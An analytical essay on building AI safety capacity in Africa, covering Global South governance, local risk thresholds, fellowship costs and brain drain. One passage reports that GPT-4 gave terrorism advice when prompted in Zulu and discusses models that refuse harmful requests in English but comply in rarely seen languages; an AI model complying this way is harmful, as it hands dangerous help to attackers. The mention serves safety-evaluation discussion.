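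Abungu and colleagues warned that Global South influence could work against safety. If governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial to their development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their own rules on data and labour. In 2026, the South Centre told the Geneva meeting that AI was "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), it praised India's AI summit, the first of its kind in the Global South, for showing how to put poorer countries' needs at the centre of the agenda. A government can want both development and safety, and it can ask for computing power or training without wanting weak rules. But if Global South countries are shaping the agenda, they have so far pushed it more towards access and capacity than towards catastrophic risk.

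Expert bodies offer trained researchers a more direct route. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has members from Ethiopia, Cabo Verde and South Africa. In its preliminary report, published just before the Geneva dialogue, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The dialogue's co-chairs produced a non-binding summary, and the dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

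A sceptic could reply that nearly all these countries only consume frontier AI, so their views on how to build it hardly matter. Abungu and colleagues answer that excluding them would breed suspicion and weaken support for any agreement. They add that many voters in rich countries, some with family ties to the Global South, would also object. The sceptic is right that an African government has no clear way to stop a dangerous training run, and neither answer shows otherwise. But consumers have some power, since a health ministry can refuse to buy a system until it passes a test under local conditions, provided that someone can design the test.

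### Local knowledge

Every safety evaluation rests on assumptions about where people will use the system. Ireri and colleagues describe a "portability gap", meaning that a result from one setting may not hold in another. In January 2026, for example, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose a company tests such a tool on the assumption that a doctor will check its advice. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage, and only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity. A clinic there may have no doctor to catch the tool's mistakes, and a power cut may stop anyone else from catching them. The same answers could therefore do far more harm in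 that clinic than in the setting the company assumed.

The paper's historical parallel is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak health systems struggled to treat existing cases while the money went into eradication. Although the hazard was the same in each region, people's exposure to it and the weaknesses of local institutions differed.

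Ireri and colleagues consider only severe risks, which they define as risks from frontier AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses worth 5% of a country's GDP. Hundreds of deaths within a few weeks would also count. The harm must meet two further conditions. The first, "amplification", requires that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI, a standard borrowed from the "but-for" test that courts use to assign liability. A massacre whose killers used a chatbot would not count if it would have been just as deadly without one. The second, "suddenness", requires the harm to arrive fast enough to overwhelm a society's ordinary ability to cope, which excludes a thousand deaths spread over ten years.

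The economic threshold is a response to AI companies' frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 framework and OpenAI's 2025 one both refer to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The comparison below uses the paper's GDP figures to measure a loss of $200 billion, near the bottom of that range, against the 5% threshold.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | about 6% |
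| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | about 150% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | about 24,000% |

The two standards are nearly the same for Britain, but for Kenya the company figure is about 30 times higher than the other. A disaster costing Kenya $20 billion, or 15% of its GDP, would fall well below the company figure. Ireri and colleagues therefore want companies to adopt relative thresholds.

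The practical gap is smaller than it looks in the table. Thousands of deaths would also meet the threshold in the company frameworks, so they would exclude only economic disasters without mass casualties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its financial threshold at $1 billion, which is less than 1% of Kenya's GDP. Companies also mostly test whether a model has dangerous abilities, which doesn't depend on the size of the victim's economy. A lower threshold would matter more for deciding which African scenarios to study.

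Some of this testing doesn't need anyone in Africa. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu, a failure that a researcher in Toronto could look for with translation software. The same researcher would find it much harder to judge which rumour could start a massacre in a particular district, or what a nurse will do when the power fails. Ireri and colleagues suggest that AI specialists, who may be abroad, estimate what a model can do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate the consequences. Many of the people needed are therefore not AI safety researchers, though someone has to know enough about both AI and these other fields to combine the estimates.

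The paper sets out a framework but doesn't report an experiment in which a model passed the standard tests and then failed dangerously under African conditions. One clear example of such a failure would strengthen the argument more than further theory would.

Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ireri and colleagues concede that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures of this kind than to produce distinct ones. The mathematics of training and the basic model designs are the same everywhere, and African data is part of the wider range of human behaviour. But places differ in how far their conditions depart from the training data. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests in English might comply in a language it has rarely seen, which would show that it had learned a narrower rule than its developers intended. African settings may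 therefore be useful for finding faults, but an alignment researcher in Nairobi has no special advantage in fixing them.

### Whose harms count?

The suddenness condition excludes many of the harms that other African researchers care about most. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or assist a chemical attack, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions put a system to use. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on a committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that safety bodies overweight model risks. Her examples of deployment risks, whose harm she calls "slow violence", include credit scoring that quietly shuts out informal workers and welfare systems that allow no appeal. Another is medical mistranslation. The UN panel found that machines had translated "antibiotics"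 as "insecticides".

A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause all of these. Orembo also points out that common remedies, such as transparency reports, assume that courts, regulators and journalists will act on what they learn. Disclosure may change nothing where those institutions are weak. Several governments made related complaints in Geneva. Pakistan's delegate observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

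The criticism fits the AI safety institutes, which mainly test models for dangerous abilities, better than it fits the UN. Before the Geneva meeting, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) made avoiding such harm part of its central question. But Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists safety as only one of four themes, alongside opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, and human rights.

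Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns, and there are good reasons to keep them central to AI safety. A catastrophe that starts elsewhere could still harm Africa, though at the February roundtable Thigo dismissed the chance of an AI pressing a nuclear button there. An engineered pandemic could reach Nairobi from anywhere, and a region with few doctors would probably cope worse than most. Mass death is also irreversible, whereas a government can, at least in principle, repeal an unfair welfare rule and compensate the people it hurt. Few people anywhere specialise in catastrophic risks from AI, while everyday harms fall within the remit of data protection authorities, labour lawyers and consumer groups, although these are often short of money.

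Broadening the meaning of "safety" may not help the people who want more attention to justice. *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), from the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, describes a webinar at which Jantina de Vries warned that ethics could lose its critical edge if safety absorbed it, because people might treat political problems as technical ones. Whether a state should make a digital identity compulsory, for example, is a political question that testing models cannot settle.

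Both sides nevertheless want African institutions that can test imported systems. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 countries cannot each build their own. Wiaterek and colleagues had proposed a similar task force 14 months earlier. Some of the institute's work would serve both purposes, because the same speakers of Hausa or Amharic could check whether a model mistranslates a prescription and whether it will help someone make a poison. With a staff of ten, though, the institute would soon have to choose between them. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models for general abilities such as helping with biological weapons, so an African body would probably add more by looking for local routes to severe harm that nobody else is testing.

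## Is this work a low priority?

A funder and an African government could both agree that AI safety needs researchers in Nairobi and still give the work a low priority. The funder might expect its money to achieve more in Berkeley, where the mentors already live, and the government might prioritize electricity.

### Why not recruit near the hubs?

Kaleem (2023), who grew up in South Africa and moved to Boston, makes one of the frankest cases for staying close to the hubs. *An Elephant in the Community Building room* contrasts two ways of building the effective altruism movement. "Global EA" spreads the movement's ideas as widely as possible, because anyone anywhere might do more good as a result. "Narrow EA" looks for the few people with the most influence or promise, because a small number of people hold most of the power to change things.

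Kaleem used to favour the global approach but now thinks the narrow one is probably right, since money is limited. Travel to a conference in Britain or the United States often costs about four times as much for someone from South Africa or India as for a local, and organisers must also sponsor visas. It isn't clear that people from far away are more skilled than locals, and the movement is far from running out of recruits near its hubs. Kaleem even considers the move to Boston a waste, reasoning that a local graduate could have done the same work.

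Kaleem is uneasy about this view, and admits that there is little empirical evidence for it, that it may underrate diversity and that the choice between the two approaches may be a false one. The post is also about groups and conferences, where travel is a much larger part of the cost than it is in a fellowship. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship set aside 5% of their budget for travel, or about $1,000 per fellow, according to their funding request on Manifund. One commenter on Kaleem's post guessed that moving someone to the United States costs between $5,000 and $100,000, which is not much if that person then does decades of useful work.

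The point about recruits is harder to answer. The field lacks experienced people, so another large pool of beginners doesn't help much by itself. Supporters of programmes in the Global South reply that ability is spread far more evenly than opportunity. MATS, the largest AI safety fellowship, runs two rounds a year in Berkeley and London, each with 100 fellows, and wants to expand each round to 120. The relevant comparison is between the last 20 fellows admitted to each round and the best people in Lagos or Lima who cannot get to either city. Some of the second group are probably better, but nobody has measured how many.

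Visas are a barrier. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, offers London as a fallback for anyone who can't get an American visa, which suggests that visa problems are common enough to plan for.

A new hub could also do harm. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* concedes that researchers may gain a lot from being near one another, so a hub that draws people away from San Francisco or London could leave the field worse off. But the field loses nothing when a hub attracts someone who couldn't have worked in San Francisco for lack of a visa. The people able to set up a hub could also be doing other valuable work. Cape Town has at least attracted a second fellowship. PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy, chose the city for its first winter programme, from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS had helped with the operations of the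 first fellowship, so it knew the location but was hardly neutral about it.

### What a fellow costs

Supporters also say that local programmes are cheaper. The Cape Town organisers budgeted about $20,500 per fellow for three months, roughly half the cost of the closest equivalent, the 12-week MATS programme. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, told potential donors in November 2025 that each additional fellow would cost $40,800.

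The table below breaks down the difference. It combines Kidd's total with the stipend and computing budget that MATS advertised for summer 2026, on the assumption that the total covers both.

| Cost per fellow | Cape Town | MATS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $9,400 | $15,000 | $5,600 |
| Computing | $400 | $12,000 | $11,600 |
| Everything else | $10,700 | $13,800 | $3,100 |
| Total | $20,500 | $40,800 | $20,300 |

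If that assumption holds, Cape Town is cheaper mainly because it gives its fellows smaller stipends and computing budgets. Housing, food, travel and staff together account for only about $3,100 of the gap. The smaller stipend is partly a real saving, since living in Cape Town costs less than living in Berkeley. But cloud computing costs much the same everywhere, so MATS could make the same saving by cutting its own fellows' computing budgets. The comparison is rough, because Cape Town also received donated computing time, and Kidd's figure for one extra fellow may leave out fixed costs that the Cape Town figure includes.

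MATS has since become more generous. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full programme. That stipend alone would raise the cost per fellow to about $45,000, $24,500 more than in Cape Town. For winter 2027, MATS also offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. A fellow who spent all of it would cost roughly $81,000, four times the Cape Town figure. Not every programme in a rich city pays this much. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, offers most fellows a £6,000 stipend and up to £2,000 towards housing. The stipend comes to about £670 a week, compared with roughly $690 in Cape Town.

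Cost per fellow doesn't measure what fellows do afterwards. Kidd reports that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, so at $40,800 per fellow, MATS spends $51,000 for each one who stays in the field. The Cape Town programme would match that if only four of its ten fellows stayed, but it is too early to tell whether they will. Averages can also mislead, because a few alumni may matter far more than the rest. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded AI safety organisations or teams, including Apollo Research, whose founder says it would not exist without MATS. One such organisation could be worth more than all the money saved by running a cheaper fellowship.

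Both sums also include people who would have entered the field anyway. Cape Town may well have had some, because the organisers say its applicants included people from Oxford and Stanford and people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A less polished applicant from Khartoum might gain more from the same place but would be a riskier choice.

The most-quoted number about the fellowship, its 1,000 or more applicants, shows that many people want such a place, but not how many of them were good or how many were African. The fellows came from eight countries, six of them outside Africa, so at most four of the ten were African. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* promised that at least 30% would come from South Africa, and at least one came from Sudan, so the number was probably four. If a funder cared only about African researchers, ten fellows at $20,500 each would cost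 about $51,000 per African fellow, more than Kidd's price for a place at MATS.

That calculation is a little unfair, as the Indian and Brazilian fellows also came from the Global South and the local staff gained experience. Still, the fellowship is better value as a cheap international programme than as a way to train African researchers. ILINA is probably cheaper for that purpose, since its stipends are smaller and its work is mostly online.

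### Jobs, brain drain and short timelines

Small programmes far from the hubs are easily hurt by events elsewhere. Until November 2022 it was fairly easy to fund an experimental AI safety project in a country like Brazil. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruist causes lost a major source of money. Many projects in poorer countries stalled, and some organisers with families to support couldn't wait for the money to return. Interest came back in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had made the subject respectable.

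The main risk is doing the work badly. An official whose first meeting with an AI safety group is amateurish may listen to another lobby next time. This is a reason to start with a small course and feedback from experienced people, and to approach ministers later.

A shortage of local jobs is a more lasting problem. The Cape Town organisers say that demand for AI safety researchers is growing at three South African universities, but few other cities on the continent have even one such employer, so many good trainees will leave. A programme that aims to find talent for the field can still succeed if they do, but leaving defeats much of the purpose if the aim is to give Kenya's government an adviser or to test AI systems under Kenyan conditions. Supporters often argue for both aims, but one researcher can rarely serve both.

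A country can also lose the skills of people who stay, which Nash (2025), in *The Charity Trap*, calls "brain misallocation". In one example, an international charity offers $600 a month to a graduate earning $150, and the graduate learns to write grant proposals instead of running a business or a public service. Kenya alone has more than 11,000 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), with over 70,000 employees.

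The best evidence comes from rural Uganda, where an NGO began to provide basic healthcare. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, studied villages that already had a government health worker. In half of these villages that the NGO entered, it hired that worker away, healthcare got worse and infant mortality rose. Where it hired somebody else, health improved. The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), attributes the difference to the supply of skilled labour. The NGO tended to hire the government worker where skilled people were scarce and to add a second worker where they were not.

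AI safety programmes pay enough to poach staff. Cape Town's $3,000 a month is five times the salary that tempts the graduate in Nash's example. But a few dozen fellows will not distort the labour market of a country with 70,000 NGO workers. The Ugandan result suggests looking at whom the programmes hire. A law graduate in Nairobi is probably easy to replace, but a data protection regulator may have only one or two people who understand machine learning, and losing one to a fellowship could do real damage. A programme could avoid most of this harm by recruiting students or letting officials keep their jobs while taking part.

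A subtler risk is that foreign money leads governments to spend less of their own. Nash cites a study in Ghana that found government funding fell by 6.8% in the sectors where an NGO was active. A ministry that gets free briefings from a foreign-funded research group has less reason to hire its own analyst.

Time is the other constraint. If AI systems will soon do most research, a programme that takes five years to produce a researcher may produce one too late, and the money should go to people who already have the skills. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving defended training in a 2026 essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The basic argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field adds a second career to their own. The grant-maker urges many people now taking research and policy jobs to start or join training organisations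 instead.

One reader, commenting on the essay, guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The grant-maker replied that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students. Mark Gitau of ILINA is a modest example. The reader also agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications, where most African programmes have concentrated. The objection weighs against the University of Cape Town's slower route through honours and master's degrees. A longer horizon reverses the advice. A commenter on Kaleem's post pointed out that if Nigeria is a global power in 50 years, building a community there now could be a very good investment.

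We can learn little about the Global South from Coefficient Giving's evidence. Its 2023 survey asked 329 people, who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, to name the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The essay doesn't break the results down by country, and most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022. The organisers recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through training organisations. The essay also profiles nine people who now do prominent work. Several started in student groups at places such as Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge, and none of the nine profiles describes a programme in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

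The stories suggest that the benefit of meeting someone who already works in the field might carry over. Such a meeting, at a weekend retreat or through an internship, was often the turning point. A student group in Ibadan costs very little to run, but it can't easily arrange these introductions. Online mentoring and visits from abroad might provide that contact, though the survey doesn't test either.

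Some trainees end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. MATS commented under the essay that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job that advances AI capabilities. African programmes have published no such figure. The ratio could well be worse where safety jobs are scarce and technology companies are hiring.

### More urgent needs

The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa shouldn't be talking about AI while so many people lack electricity. On this view, AI safety is a luxury for countries that have already met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan, who found little attention to frontier risks in African governments' speeches and AI strategies, also try to answer this argument.

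They read all the documents in full, including speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and coded them by hand because there were too few for automated methods. They rated each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how detailed its plans were for putting policy into practice. They sorted the speeches by posture: "development champions" talk mainly about growth, "governance advocates" stress regulation and responsible use, and "strategic balancers" combine the two.

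Only Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies scored high on safety, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low. Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda counted as development champions because of their speeches.

Ethiopia, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda all scored lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, a pattern the paper doesn't dwell on. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Safety seems to get into documents, which consultants and civil servants often help to write, more easily than into what leaders choose to say. But the differences are small, the scale is subjective, and the paper reports no check by a second coder.

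Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones. The structural risks include a few states or companies gaining too much power through AI, the erosion of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Since governments focused mostly on the proximate risks, a high safety score doesn't mean that a government is considering catastrophe.

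They give two replies to the luxury argument. First, the main risks have already arrived, since disinformation, surveillance and job losses are happening and dependence on foreign technology is growing. Second, the trade-off between safety and development isn't fixed. Politics shapes it, as do large technology companies by influencing what governments prioritize.

The point about present harms is right, since a deepfake that inflames an election is not a distant worry, but it mostly supports work on risks that governments already discuss. The neglected risks are the structural ones. The argument that safety work is a luxury is most plausible for these, because they are uncertain and a single African government can do little about them. The claim about technology companies may explain why safety gets little attention, but it doesn't show that safety deserves more money than a maternity ward.

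Iluobe and Selvan make a stronger argument about lock-in. Governments are choosing infrastructure, suppliers and standards now, and these will be hard to change later. A country that waits until it is richer may find that others have settled the rules. This supports spending a little money early, for example on a few people who can read a contract for an AI system and spot what is missing. The argument is weaker support for research on the loss of control over AI, and the paper doesn't discuss training researchers.

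The strength of this objection also depends on who is paying. The philanthropists who fund ILINA and most of the Cape Town fellowship want to reduce catastrophic risks, and if they didn't support these programmes they would probably fund something like MATS rather than Kenyan clinics. The objection has more force against the African Hub, whose British and Canadian development money could have gone to health or schools. It would have the most force against a national AI safety institute paid for by taxpayers in a country where half the population has no electricity.
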